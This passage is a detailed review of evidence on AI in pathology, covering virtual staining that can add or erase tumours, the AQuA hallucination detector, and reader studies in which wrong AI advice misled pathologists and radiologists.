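Unpaired training needs only a set of images in each stain, which can come from different patients. The best-known method, CycleGAN, converts an image to the other stain and back, then penalises any difference from the original:

cycle error = |back(forward(image)) − image|

Requiring the network to restore the original image from the computed one doesn't ensure that the computed image shows everything in the tissue. The network can store faint traces of the original in the computed image and use them to restore it. It can therefore produce a computed image with no visible tumour and still restore an original that has one.

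### Tumours added to and removed from brain scans

In the classic demonstration, *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) converted brain scans from one type of magnetic resonance image (Flair) into another (T1). They compared a GAN trained on paired images, a network trained on pixel error alone, and CycleGAN. They trained 11 models with each method, raising the share of target images with a tumour from 0 percent for the first model to 100 percent for the last.

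The trained models then converted 300 new images, 53 percent of which showed a tumour. An image classifier, used in place of a doctor, labelled the results. The more tumours there were in CycleGAN's target training images, the more appeared in its output. A model trained with only healthy targets removed tumours, and one trained with only tumour targets added them to healthy brains. Paired training gave steadier results, though its pixel error still varied with the mix of training images. The network trained on pixel error alone was the most consistent, but it failed to reproduce tumours if its training images contained none.

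The experiment establishes how such errors arise, but it gives little indication of how often they occur in practice, because the scans were synthetic, the training sets were deliberately extreme, and the classifier was only 80 percent accurate. It also suggests a problem for pathology that better pairing won't solve, because a rare disease may be missing from the training images altogether. Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret converted images directly without proper tools to verify the conversion, and they listed automatic H&E staining among the uses that worried them. A later review, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), suggests penalising errors more heavily inside regions that experts have outlined, such as tumours, but this would protect only the outlined features.

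### Convincing images and similarity scores

Vasiljević, Nisar and colleagues (2022), in *CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer*, studied this kind of conversion in tissue images. They made small changes to a network's design, such as using a different normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers passing through it. The resulting versions all produced visually appealing stains, but the stains differed from one another and from real ones. The versions also differed greatly in how well they corrected for variation between slides, which can disrupt other software. The researchers conclude that judging such images by eye can be misleading.

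In *HistDiT* (2026), immunologists saw real and computed HER2 stains, each with the matching H&E image, and could not consistently tell which were real. This result does not show that the computed stains are accurate, because a stain can look real and still show the wrong amount of HER2. A convincing appearance makes that error more dangerous. The paper nevertheless takes the result as confirmation that the model captures complex staining patterns, and it leaves tests of diagnostic grading to future studies.

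Numerical scores have a similar weakness. Gubanov, Illarionova and colleagues (2026) note in *HAPS* that developers still mostly use general measures of image similarity. *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* (2025) describes two of the most common ones as not robust enough for this purpose. A dividing cell about 40 pixels across covers 0.08 percent of a field of 1,424 by 1,424 pixels, so an invented one would barely change an average over the whole field, though it could help push a tumour into a higher grade. Gubanov and colleagues propose a score that follows experts' assessments more closely, but it still requires a real stain for comparison, which a laboratory that has replaced chemical staining won't have.

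### AQuA, a detector that works without the real stain

Huang and colleagues, in Aydogan Ozcan's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), built AQuA to solve this problem and published the work in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2025. AQuA starts with the autofluorescence image and the computed H&E stain. One network converts the stain back into autofluorescence, and another turns that into H&E again. The cycle repeats, usually until there are five images of each kind, of which only the first autofluorescence image is a real measurement. Small inconsistencies grow with each round. Several classifiers (four for kidney, five for lung) examine the full sequence, and AQuA accepts or rejects the stain based on their average score.

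The researchers needed good and poor stains to train and test the classifiers, so they saved copies of their staining network throughout its training. They treated early copies with high error as poor models and late copies with low error as good ones, and left out those in between. They gave each image the label of the model that produced it.

| | Kidney | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test set | 3 | 1 |
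| Accuracy | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Share of poor models' images rejected | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The lung test set had 2,412 images. The paper gives the size of the kidney set as about 2,100 images in one place and 988 in another. The smaller figure fits the described method, in which 13 models each stained the same 76 fields. Many images in each set therefore show the same few pieces of tissue. The kidney patients had diseases other than cancer and the lung patients were transplant recipients, so these results don't show how AQuA would handle computed stains of tumours.

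The repeated conversions also contributed less to accuracy than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. AQuA's accuracy was 98.4 percent in kidney and 96.6 percent in lung with five classifiers and no repetition. With five rounds but only one classifier, its accuracy in kidney fell to 46 percent, the score that results from rejecting every image.

Huang and colleagues claim that AQuA outperforms pathologists. Three board-certified pathologists judged 200 computed images from each organ, half from good models and half from poor ones, without seeing the real stain. Huang and colleagues kept only the images that all three passed or all three failed, 127 from kidney and 99 from lung. AQuA accepted every one of these images that came from a good model and rejected every one that came from a poor model. The pathologists accepted 98.5 percent of the good models' kidney images and 98.3 percent of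 their lung images, but they also accepted some images from the poor models. The "98.5%" agreement in the paper's abstract therefore covers only images from good models.

The pathologists missed some important errors. In images they approved, nuclei were missing from the filtering units and tubules of the kidney, and certain lung cells were stained too faintly. Other computed lung images showed what looked like abnormal cell divisions where the real stain showed normal cells, or black pigment that suggested smoking where the real stain showed very little. In an image from a transplant patient, a poor model erased many of the immune cells that indicated rejection of the organ. AQuA flagged the model, but the image looked well stained, and Huang and colleagues argue that it could have led a pathologist to report no rejection.

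So AQuA caught errors that looked realistic to experts. But the comparison with pathologists favours AQuA, because its classifiers had learned to recognise the output of undertrained copies of the same network, while the pathologists judged whether the stain looked acceptable. AQuA could also reject an image because it came from a poor model, without finding a specific error such as a false nucleus. A hospital would presumably use a well-trained model, so the rare hallucinations of such a model are the ones that matter. AQuA's training labels would have counted those images as good.

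AQuA did recognise poor stains from models that had failed in another way, because they were trained on too few images. But it accepted a lung image, almost entirely red blood cells, that the pathologists had rejected. Huang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of such images in its training set. An adapted version reached 87.6 percent accuracy on chemically stained lung slides from 49 sites, which may be closer to the accuracy to expect on varied material.

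False alarms would also matter in practice, since the lung figures imply that AQuA rejected about 3.6 percent of the good models' images. A billion-pixel slide contains roughly a thousand fields of the size used in that test, so a good slide might produce about 36 false alarms. In UCLA's *Autonomous detection of AI hallucinations in digital pathology*, Ozcan likens AQuA to a second opinion that ensures each slide is safe for diagnosis, but the evidence doesn't yet support that claim.

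### Diagnoses from computed and chemical stains

The most useful studies have pathologists make diagnoses from both virtual and chemical stains. An early study found no major disagreement between the two sets of diagnoses, according to the review *Emerging Advances to Transform Histopathology Using Virtual Staining*.

*Label-Free Virtual HER2 Immunohistochemical Staining of Breast Tissue using Deep Learning* reports a blinded comparison of 12 virtual HER2 slides with the 12 matching chemical ones. Three breast pathologists scored all of them from 0 to 3+. Their scores matched the reference in 22 of 36 readings of the virtual slides and 19 of 36 of the chemical slides. The difference of three readings could easily be due to chance. The low totals show that HER2 scoring varies so much between readers that a small study could miss a real defect in the virtual stain.

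*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Virtual Histopathology* tested computed H&E images of 16 skin specimens. Readers recognised cancer with a sensitivity of 96.7 percent on the computed images and 95.6 percent on the chemically stained ones. Specificity was 95.2 and 85.7 percent respectively, but only three specimens were benign. The primary diagnosis agreed between the two kinds of image in 95.5 percent of comparisons.

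For transplant biopsies, *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies* found agreement of roughly 80 to 95 percent and calls this a "robust demonstration of diagnostic equivalence". This claim is too strong. As the paper says, pathologists disagree about transplant rejection even with chemical stains, and adjacent slices of tissue differ, so these sources must explain some of the 5 to 20 percent disagreement. But to show that the virtual stain adds no errors, researchers would need to know how often the same readers disagree when they read two chemical stains.

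These studies are also too small to find rare errors. If a virtual stain produced a dangerous hallucination in one specimen in 200, a study of 16 specimens would have a 92 percent chance of including no such specimen.

In many other evaluations, experts only rate the stain. In *Artificial intelligence assisted multi-model pathological diagnosis of breast cancer*, five experts scored 18 pairs of images for features such as nuclear detail, and their scores did not differ significantly between virtual and chemical H&E. A virtual image with several well-stained nuclei that are not in the tissue could still score very well on such a test.

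A computed stain can still be useful as advice. In *Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN for high-fidelity virtual p16 and Ki-67 staining*, two pathologists graded precancerous changes of the cervix, first from H&E images alone and then with two protein stains computed from the same images. Their accuracy rose from 68.2 to 74.6 percent. The computed stains contained no new measurement of the tissue, but they may have helped by drawing attention to patterns already present in the images. The study did not compare them with chemical stains of the same proteins, so it does not show how much of the benefit of chemical stains they can provide.

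### What a pathologist can still check

A computed stain changes the evidence a pathologist examines. If it shows a normal-looking nucleus where there is none, looking more closely at the screen will not reveal the error. Experience may not help much either, because the pathologist can judge the image correctly and still be wrong about the tissue.

After stain conversion, a pathologist can still check the original H&E slide to confirm that a cell in the computed image is real, but that slide can't confirm the HER2 colour. After virtual staining of unstained tissue, a laboratory can still apply the chemical stain to the same section, as Huang and colleagues did, but doing this for every patient would remove most of the savings. Staining a random sample would reveal how often the software fails, but it wouldn't protect patients outside the sample. Pathologists could also order a chemical stain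 when a case looks odd, but a realistic hallucination wouldn't look odd.

Computed stains appear to remain mostly in research, unlike the classifiers already authorised for reading chemically stained slides. In May 2026 the company Pictor Labs was offering its virtual stains for research use only. The hardware is not a major obstacle. R&D World describes a Pictor Labs system that connects to existing slide scanners and runs on a desktop computer costing 4,699 dollars.

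## Reader experiments on wrong AI diagnoses

Pathologists can check a classifier's label against the chemically stained slide, but in reader experiments they often accepted wrong labels. In most of these experiments, pathologists were still more accurate overall with AI, because the software was right much more often than wrong.

### Right and wrong advice on liver cancer

The first clear result came from a Stanford University study, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020). Eleven pathologists were asked to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma, which arises from liver cells, from cholangiocarcinoma, which arises from the bile ducts. The distinction matters because a liver transplant is an accepted treatment for hepatocellular carcinoma but often not an option for cholangiocarcinoma.

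Each of the 11 pathologists read the same 80 whole-slide images twice, at least two weeks apart. They had AI for half the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second. For an assisted slide, the pathologist picked an area of tumour and uploaded it to the program, which returned a probability for each cancer and a heat map of the areas that best fitted each diagnosis. A liver specialist had confirmed the reference diagnoses from the tissue, any extra stains and the patient's records, whereas the pathologists in the experiment saw only the H&E slide.

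The program was right in 84.2 percent of the assisted readings. Assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 4.3 when the program was right and by about 0.25 when it was wrong. At those ratios, a pathologist who is right 90 percent of the time without assistance would be right about 97 percent of the time with correct advice and about 69 percent of the time with wrong advice. The estimate for wrong advice is imprecise, but even the mildest value in its 95 percent confidence interval is a halving of the odds.

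The two effects nearly cancelled out. The group made 790 correct diagnoses in 880 readings without AI and 804 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kiani and colleagues also analysed a subset of nine pathologists, whose improvement just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The two they left out did not fit any of the study's three experience groups. Their combined accuracy fell from 96.9 to 93.1 percent with AI, so excluding them increased the measured improvement, and the subset result is weak evidence of a benefit.

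The evidence of harm from wrong advice is stronger. Accuracy fell on the slides where the program was wrong and rose on those where it was right, whereas ordinary inconsistency between two readings should change diagnoses in both directions.

The design complicates this because the program judged only the area that the pathologist uploaded. A pathologist who misread a slide in the assisted session might have uploaded a misleading area, and so helped to cause the program's mistake rather than the reverse.

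### How accurate a tool has to be

These results make it possible to estimate how often a program must be right before it helps more than it harms. Let U be the pathologists' accuracy without AI, R their accuracy with right advice and W their accuracy with wrong advice. If the program is right in a share m of cases, then:

accuracy with AI = m × R + (1 − m) × W

Setting this equal to U gives the break-even point:

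break-even m = (U − W) ÷ (R − W)

Kiani and colleagues report the three accuracies separately for easier tumours (grades 1 and 2), which still look fairly like the tissue they came from, and harder ones (grade 3), which mostly do not.

| | Grades 1 and 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI (U) | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy with right advice (R) | 98.2% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice (W) | 65.4% | 31.0% |
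| Break-even accuracy of the program | about 80% | about 71% |

For grade 3, the break-even point is (0.76 − 0.31) ÷ (0.947 − 0.31), or 0.71. It is lower even though wrong advice reduced accuracy much more on these tumours, because pathologists working alone got 24 percent of them wrong and right advice therefore had more errors to correct.

A program also tends to be less accurate on hard cases. The paper's main text does not give the program's accuracy by grade, but the totals and confidence intervals imply that it was right in about 75 of 110 readings of grade 3 tumours, or 68 percent, which is just below break-even. The same reconstruction gives 84 correct diagnoses of these tumours without AI and 82 with it. On grades 1 and 2, the program was right about 86 percent of the time, and correct diagnoses rose from 706 to 722 out of 770 with AI. The drop of two on grade 3 is far too small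 to establish harm, but the slight overall gain came entirely from the easier tumours, which pathologists already diagnosed more accurately without AI.

The break-even figures are only an illustration, because U is an average over all slides, while W covers only those that the program got wrong, which may be harder for people too. Suppose that pathologists working alone would get 80 percent right on the grade 1 and 2 slides that the program gets wrong, and so about 93.5 percent on the rest. Wrong advice would then lower their accuracy by 14.6 points instead of 26.3, and the break-even point would drop from 80 to about 76 percent.

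The formula also counts all errors equally. A hospital that considers one of the two mistakes worse would need a different threshold.

### Missed carcinomas in throat biopsies

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) examined individual mistakes more closely. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals read 115 slides of biopsies from the larynx and the neighbouring part of the throat, with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. They classified each slide as no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can precede cancer. No special stain separates these four categories, and pathologists often disagree about them.

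Eight pathologists each read 39 carcinoma slides, giving 312 readings. AI raised their sensitivity, the share of carcinomas they recognised, from 82.7 to 88.8 percent, so misses fell from about 54 to 35. The improvement was statistically significant, but on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one.

Of the 35 remaining misses, 19 were on six slides where the program had also missed the carcinoma. Some of these slides showed tissue that had been crushed or cut at an angle, and one had carcinoma under a surface that looked normal. In five of the 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the carcinoma without AI. These five appear to be negative consultations, though a few may be ordinary inconsistency. In the other 14, the pathologist apparently missed the carcinoma both with and without AI, so the program can hardly have caused those misses.

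The eight pathologists often overruled the program when it was wrong. It missed carcinoma on six slides, so they received wrong advice in 48 readings, and they still found the carcinoma in 29 of them. They missed it in the other 19. In their remaining misses (16 by subtraction, although the paper counts 15), the program correctly labelled the slide as carcinoma, usually with a high confidence score, but the pathologist called it high-grade dysplasia. The pathologists would have missed 48 carcinomas if they had always copied the program. They missed 54 alone and 35 when they combined its advice with their own judgment. On these slides, too little trust in the program was therefore at least as common a problem as too much.

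Some misses were also worse than others, because a patient with a carcinoma is in much more danger from a report of normal tissue than from a report of high-grade dysplasia. In one reading, a head and neck specialist accepted the program's label of high-grade dysplasia. Another specialist rejected a label of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade, which was wrong but closer to the truth. Two less specialised readers, one of them newly certified, accepted labels of low-grade or no dysplasia.

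The paper's abstract makes one benefit look larger than it was. It says that assisted pathologists were more accurate on high-grade dysplasia, but the comparison is with the program alone. Their accuracy was 80.3 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for pathologists working without AI, and this difference was not significant.

### Confidence scores that some readers disregarded

The program in the throat study warned readers about uncertain diagnoses by showing a confidence score next to each prediction. The score was the probability of the most likely category minus that of the second most likely. If a slide got 45 percent for high-grade dysplasia and 40 percent for carcinoma, the score would be only 5 percent. Readers saw the percentage with a label of "high" or "low".

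All six missed carcinomas that misled readers had low scores. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists disregarded the scores, even though everyone had received a written guide and a video tutorial. This interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on very few diagnoses, and the paper does not report asking readers why they made them.

The score separated useful advice from less useful advice. The researchers measured agreement with the reference diagnoses by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On slides with a high score, AI raised the average kappa from 0.731 to 0.809. On slides with a low score, the average rose only from 0.522 to 0.533, and on a few of these slides the advice appears to have led readers to miss a carcinoma they had previously found.

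The program also wrongly labelled three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, two of them with high scores, and the pathologists corrected all three. Because every assisted reader saw the scores, the study cannot show whether the scores prevented other mistakes. The researchers suggest making low scores harder to ignore, for example with a pop-up alert, but they did not test this.

### An online experiment with advice that was always right

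In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) tested whether readers judge advice better when they know more about the program behind it. In an online survey, they asked 116 pathologists and students to grade 12 prostate biopsies: four without advice, four with a grade from an AI, and four with a grade and information about the AI's accuracy and how it reached its decisions.

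With advice, participants decided faster and were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent without it. The extra information made no significant difference. Reliance on the AI correlated with people's general beliefs about AI's usefulness, but not with their opinion of this particular tool. This is worrying because a careful user's trust should depend on how good the tool is.

However, the experiment couldn't detect automation bias. CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022) explains that the AI was a mock-up that always recommended the correct consensus grade, so accepting its advice was always right. The paper's suggestion that pathologists will rely on AI "regardless of accuracy" goes too far, because the experiment never varied the accuracy of the advice. Participants still got about 8 percent of the assisted cases wrong, so they did not always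 follow the advice.

It is also unclear who the participants were, because Meyer's team recruited them through an open Facebook group and did not verify their credentials. Some were students or retired pathologists, who may respond to advice differently from someone who signs out cases every day.

### Studies designed to show a benefit

Developers usually run reader studies to test whether a tool improves diagnosis. Such studies can also reveal new errors, but only if the researchers count them. Three large studies on prostate biopsies differ in whether the researchers did so.

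In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (2020), Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues gave 14 readers a program that outlined tumour glands in colours and proposed a grade. The readers' median agreement with expert graders rose from a kappa of 0.799 to 0.872, compared with 0.854 for the program alone. This version of kappa penalises large grading errors much more than small ones.

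Nine readers improved and five got slightly worse. Four of those five had been better than the program to begin with, and none of the readers who started out ahead of it improved. The losses were tiny, at most 0.013 in kappa. But kappa summarizes all of a reader's cases, so someone who corrected ten grades and made five worse would appear to have improved. The paper does not report how many grades were made worse.

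The assisted reading also always came second, at least three months after the first, so practice may explain part of the gain. To check for this, the researchers added 60 new biopsies, and the readers did even better on those, with a kappa of 0.910. This is evidence against simple memory of old cases, but it is not conclusive, because the program also did better on the new biopsies, which suggests that they were easier.

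*Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem of order by using a crossover design. Twenty general pathologists graded 240 biopsies with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. With AI, their agreement with specialists rose from 69.7 to 75.3 percent, and they were faster, more confident and more consistent with one another. The abstract reports only these net changes, not how many grades the tool made worse. Higher confidence is also a mixed result unless it rose only where the readers were right.

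Raciti, Sue and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains*, did count changed answers in both directions. Their study was the basis for the FDA's authorisation of Paige Prostate, a program that labels a slide as suspicious or benign and marks the most suspicious spot. Of the 18 pathologists mentioned in the abstract, 16 completed the study. They read 610 slides and chose "cancer or suspicious", "no cancer" or "defer for more information" for each. After recording an answer, they immediately saw the program's output and answered again.

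| Study | Readers and biopsies | Net result with AI | Errors that AI introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulten and colleagues | 14 readers, 160 biopsies (100 of them read both ways) | Kappa from 0.799 to 0.872 | No count |
| Steiner and colleagues | 20 readers, 240 biopsies | Agreement with specialists from 69.7% to 75.3% | No count in the abstract |
| Raciti and colleagues | 16 readers, 610 slides | Sensitivity from 88.7% to 96.6% | 54 answers became wrong, with conflicting figures on how many were due to AI |

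Of 9,760 pairs of answers, 341 went from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong. The researchers counted every deferral as right, reasoning that further tests would most likely have led to the correct diagnosis. Only 74 of the 341 went from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one, so by subtraction the other 267 ended as deferrals. These deferrals are still a benefit, because a deferral is far better for a patient with cancer than a report of benign tissue. But they are a smaller benefit than corrected diagnoses, and they mean more work for the laboratory.

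Similarly, only 19 of the 54 losses were outright reversals, and the rest had started as deferrals. Four reversals went from cancer to benign even though the program had correctly flagged the slides, and the researchers suspect typing errors. The other 15 went from benign to cancer, and the program had raised a false alarm in 12 of them.

The program wrongly flagged 22 benign slides, which the 16 readers saw 352 times in all, so the twelve changes from benign to cancer made up about 3 percent of those readings. For most of the slides involved, deferral was the more common response. Wrong advice seems to have done much less damage here than in the liver study, perhaps because readers could defer and had already committed to an answer. The tasks were also very different, so the comparison can't show which of these factors was responsible.

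The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many losses were due to AI. The text attributes 46 of the 54 (85.2 percent) to the program, but a caption gives 0.08 percent, which matches the other eight as a share of all 9,760 pairs. The text also defines a change driven by the program as one in which the program was correct, which can't apply to a pathologist who followed it into an error. Paige funded the study, and most of the authors were Paige employees and shareholders. The counts are still more useful than a net result alone.

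Readers examined the whole slide before they saw any AI output, so this design can't detect omission errors caused by a less careful search. A laboratory that displays the output from the start would lose the protection of that unaided examination.

In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, six pathologists looked for breast cancer metastases with and without a program that outlined suspicious areas. With the program, they found 91 percent of the small metastases instead of 83 percent. They also spent less time on slides without tumour, 111 seconds instead of 137. Faster reading is a benefit if the extra time was wasted, but it also gives some reason for concern, because a reader who hurries past unmarked tissue will occasionally miss a metastasis that the program also missed.

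### Planted errors in radiology

In all the pathology studies that used real programs, the program's own mistakes determined which cases received wrong advice. Researchers who write the advice themselves can choose those cases, and so separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. Dratsch and colleagues did this in a mammography experiment that Sánchez calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

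In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and were told it came from a newly developed AI, though no such system was used. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
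|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are large, but they include both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones, because the comparison is between the two, with no unaided reading as a baseline. The liver study shows a similar gap between right and wrong advice. For grade 3 tumours, pathologists' accuracy was 94.7 percent with right advice, 76 percent working alone and 31 percent with wrong advice.

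Experience reduced the effect in mammography but did not remove it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers appeared to be fully protected. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, in scans that included some the AI had falsely flagged. Inexperienced readers called the falsely flagged scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

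There is little evidence from pathology on whether experience protects readers from wrong AI advice. Kiani and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered accuracy at every level of experience, but they had only three pathologists in each main group. The throat study suggests that less experienced readers are at greater risk, but this finding is based on a few slides. Senior pathologists may also be misled, particularly outside their own specialty, and general pathologists read much of the world's tissue.

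### How a tool can help overall and still cause errors

An AI tool that prevents more errors than it causes improves average accuracy, but it can still lead a pathologist to misdiagnose a patient they would have diagnosed correctly alone. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports both effects in one group of students reading X-rays. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 points when the AI was right, fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong, and rose by 4.4 points overall.

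In the throat biopsies, misses fell by about 19 even though at least five readings changed from a correct diagnosis of carcinoma to a miss. At least 24 readings must therefore have changed from a miss to a correct diagnosis. The program could seem dangerous if only the five were reported, or harmless if only the net drop of 19 were.

An average near zero can hide the two effects as well. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. This result does not show that the radiologists ignored the AI, because the liver study also found no clear average change even though the advice strongly affected individual diagnoses.

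Whether a hospital should accept some new errors to reduce the total depends partly on how serious each kind is. Suppose a prostate program prevents ten missed Grade Group 1 cancers, most of which would only have needed monitoring, and causes one missed Grade Group 4 cancer. That is nine fewer errors, but patients may be no better off. None of the pathology studies above weighted its results by harm to patients, although the throat study assessed how serious individual misses were.

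The new errors may also be harder for a second pathologist to catch. Laboratories often ask for a second reading of a difficult case, which works best if the two readers make different mistakes. In the throat study, agreement between pairs of readers rose from a kappa of 0.616 without AI to 0.736 with it. Agreement rises when readers get closer to the truth, but also when they copy the same mistake. The 19 misses that matched the program's were spread over only six slides, so on average about three of the eight readers missed each one. Those slides were hard to begin with, and some readers missed them without AI too. Even so, a second opinion is less useful if it comes from a colleague who has seen the same wrong label.

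### Differences from routine work

Small numbers limit all these estimates. The main pathology experiments, except the online one, had eight to 20 readers, and there were often only a few informative slides. The totals in the liver study imply that only ten of its slides showed grade 3 tumours. A different ten could have given quite different figures for wrong advice, however many pathologists had read them.

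Researchers also chose unusual mixes of cases. Half the liver cancers were cholangiocarcinomas, though these make up about 15 percent of cancers that start in the liver. About a third of the throat biopsies showed carcinoma. Paige's study deliberately included many prostate tumours of half a millimetre or less, which are easy to overlook. This gave the program more chances to help than it would have in routine practice.

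The readers had little besides the slide to check the program against. In practice, a pathologist who suspects liver cancer can look at scans, blood tests and earlier reports, and can order more stains. For example, a high level of alpha-fetoprotein in the blood would suggest hepatocellular carcinoma and might reveal a wrong label. Agarwal and colleagues stress that doctors may have such information when the AI does not. The experiments could therefore overstate how often wrong advice would end up in a signed report.

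Other differences may work in the opposite direction. An administrator sat in on every session of the liver study, and people tend to be more careful when watched. The prostate readers in Bulten's study had eight weeks to finish 160 biopsies, while a busy pathologist with a surgeon waiting for an answer has less time to question a plausible label. But no patient depended on any of these diagnoses, so readers may have taken less care.

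The error rate is the hardest difference to correct for. The liver program was wrong in 139 of 880 assisted readings, and the mammography suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40. Readers who see that many mistakes have reason to distrust the advice. A pathologist who has seen a program be right hundreds of times in a row might well trust it more than these readers did, but none of the experiments lasted long enough to test this.

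## An experiment on how far AI estimates pull pathologists

A wrong number from AI can shift a pathologist's estimate only part of the way towards it, which is easy to overlook when the shift is small, whereas a wrong label can only be accepted or rejected. The main evidence on this in pathology comes from one online experiment, in which 28 people estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI.

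Three papers analyse the experiment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) counts the correct judgments that became wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which the AI made the same mistake as the reader. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach and colleagues) measures how far the AI's numbers pulled readers' estimates. All three use the same answers from the same people, so agreement among them does not count as replication.

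### Why the percentage matters

A genetic test on a tumour sample reads DNA from all the cells in it, including the healthy ones. Suppose every tumour cell has a mutation on one of its two copies of a gene. If tumour cells make up 25 percent of the sample, only about 12.5 percent of the gene copies carry the mutation. With fewer tumour cells, a test may miss it. In two of the three papers, Rosbach and colleagues use 25 percent tumour cells as the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

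If a pathologist estimates that 30 percent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells when the true figure is 18 percent, the laboratory may run the test, find no mutation and report a false negative, which can lead to the wrong treatment. Underestimates usually do less harm, though *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* notes that they can lead to an unnecessary repeat biopsy. The minimum percentage depends on the test. According to *Adequately defining tumor cell proportion in tissue samples for molecular testing* (2016), more sensitive tests can detect a mutation in a sample with a small percentage of tumour cells.

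Pathologists are not very good at estimating the percentage of tumour cells without help. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), nine pathologists judged 47 slides of lung tumours, using categories that were mostly ten percentage points wide. On average, the highest and lowest estimates for the same slide were 6.3 categories apart. When the true figure was below 20 percent, the study's minimum for a sufficient sample, the pathologists still judged the sample sufficient in 27 of 72 readings.

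### Twenty images, read twice

The 28 participants in the Rosbach experiment were 25 pathologists, two residents and one laboratory professional who was not a physician. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' professional network.

Each participant estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 small H&E images of breast or colorectal cancer. After a two-week washout, they repeated the task with AI. The true percentages came from public collections in which annotators had marked individual cells and at least one expert pathologist had checked the marks. These percentages are a firmer reference standard than a consensus on a grade.

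The AI was a working program that located the cells in an image, sorted them into tumour and other cells, and calculated the percentage of tumour cells. It was trained on only one of the three collections. Its detections were highly accurate on about half of the study images, but it made substantial errors on the rest. Participants saw its percentage and an example of each cell type, and could display a coloured dot on every detected cell.

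For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen. The researchers chose ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot took about that long per image. The software blurred the image three quarters of the way through the countdown. Participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended.

### Measuring the pull

The weight of advice, the share of the way to the AI's figure that a reader moves, can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and a few extreme values can distort an average. The researchers therefore used a normalised form, which always lies between 0 and 1:

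normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose a reader first estimates 20 percent, the AI gives 40, and the reader settles on 30. The ordinary weight, (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), and the normalised weight, 10 ÷ (10 + 10), are both 0.5. If the true figure is 18, the change increases the reader's error from 2 points to 12, and a sample with too few tumour cells now appears to have enough. If the true figure is 38, the same change reduces the error from 18 points to 8. Neither measure distinguishes the harmful change from the helpful one.

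The normalised form also loses the direction of the change. A reader who goes from 20 to 10 after seeing the AI's estimate of 40 has moved away from the advice. The ordinary weight is −0.5, but the normalised weight is 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, which looks like mild reliance. Any inconsistency between a reader's two estimates therefore counts as reliance on the AI.

### More accurate estimates with AI

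Participants were closer to the truth with AI, both with and without the countdown.

| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The overall improvement of about 2.4 points was statistically significant, although some of it may be due to practice.

Rosbach and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much the reader's first estimate and the AI's estimate each contributed to the final one. The reader's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. So for a given first estimate, the final estimate was about 4.4 points higher on average when the AI's estimate was 10 points higher.

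Readers gave better advice more weight. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in the 297 cases where it was closer to the truth than the reader's first estimate, and still had a weight of 0.30 in the 234 cases where it was further away.

### Whether a weight near one half is a bias

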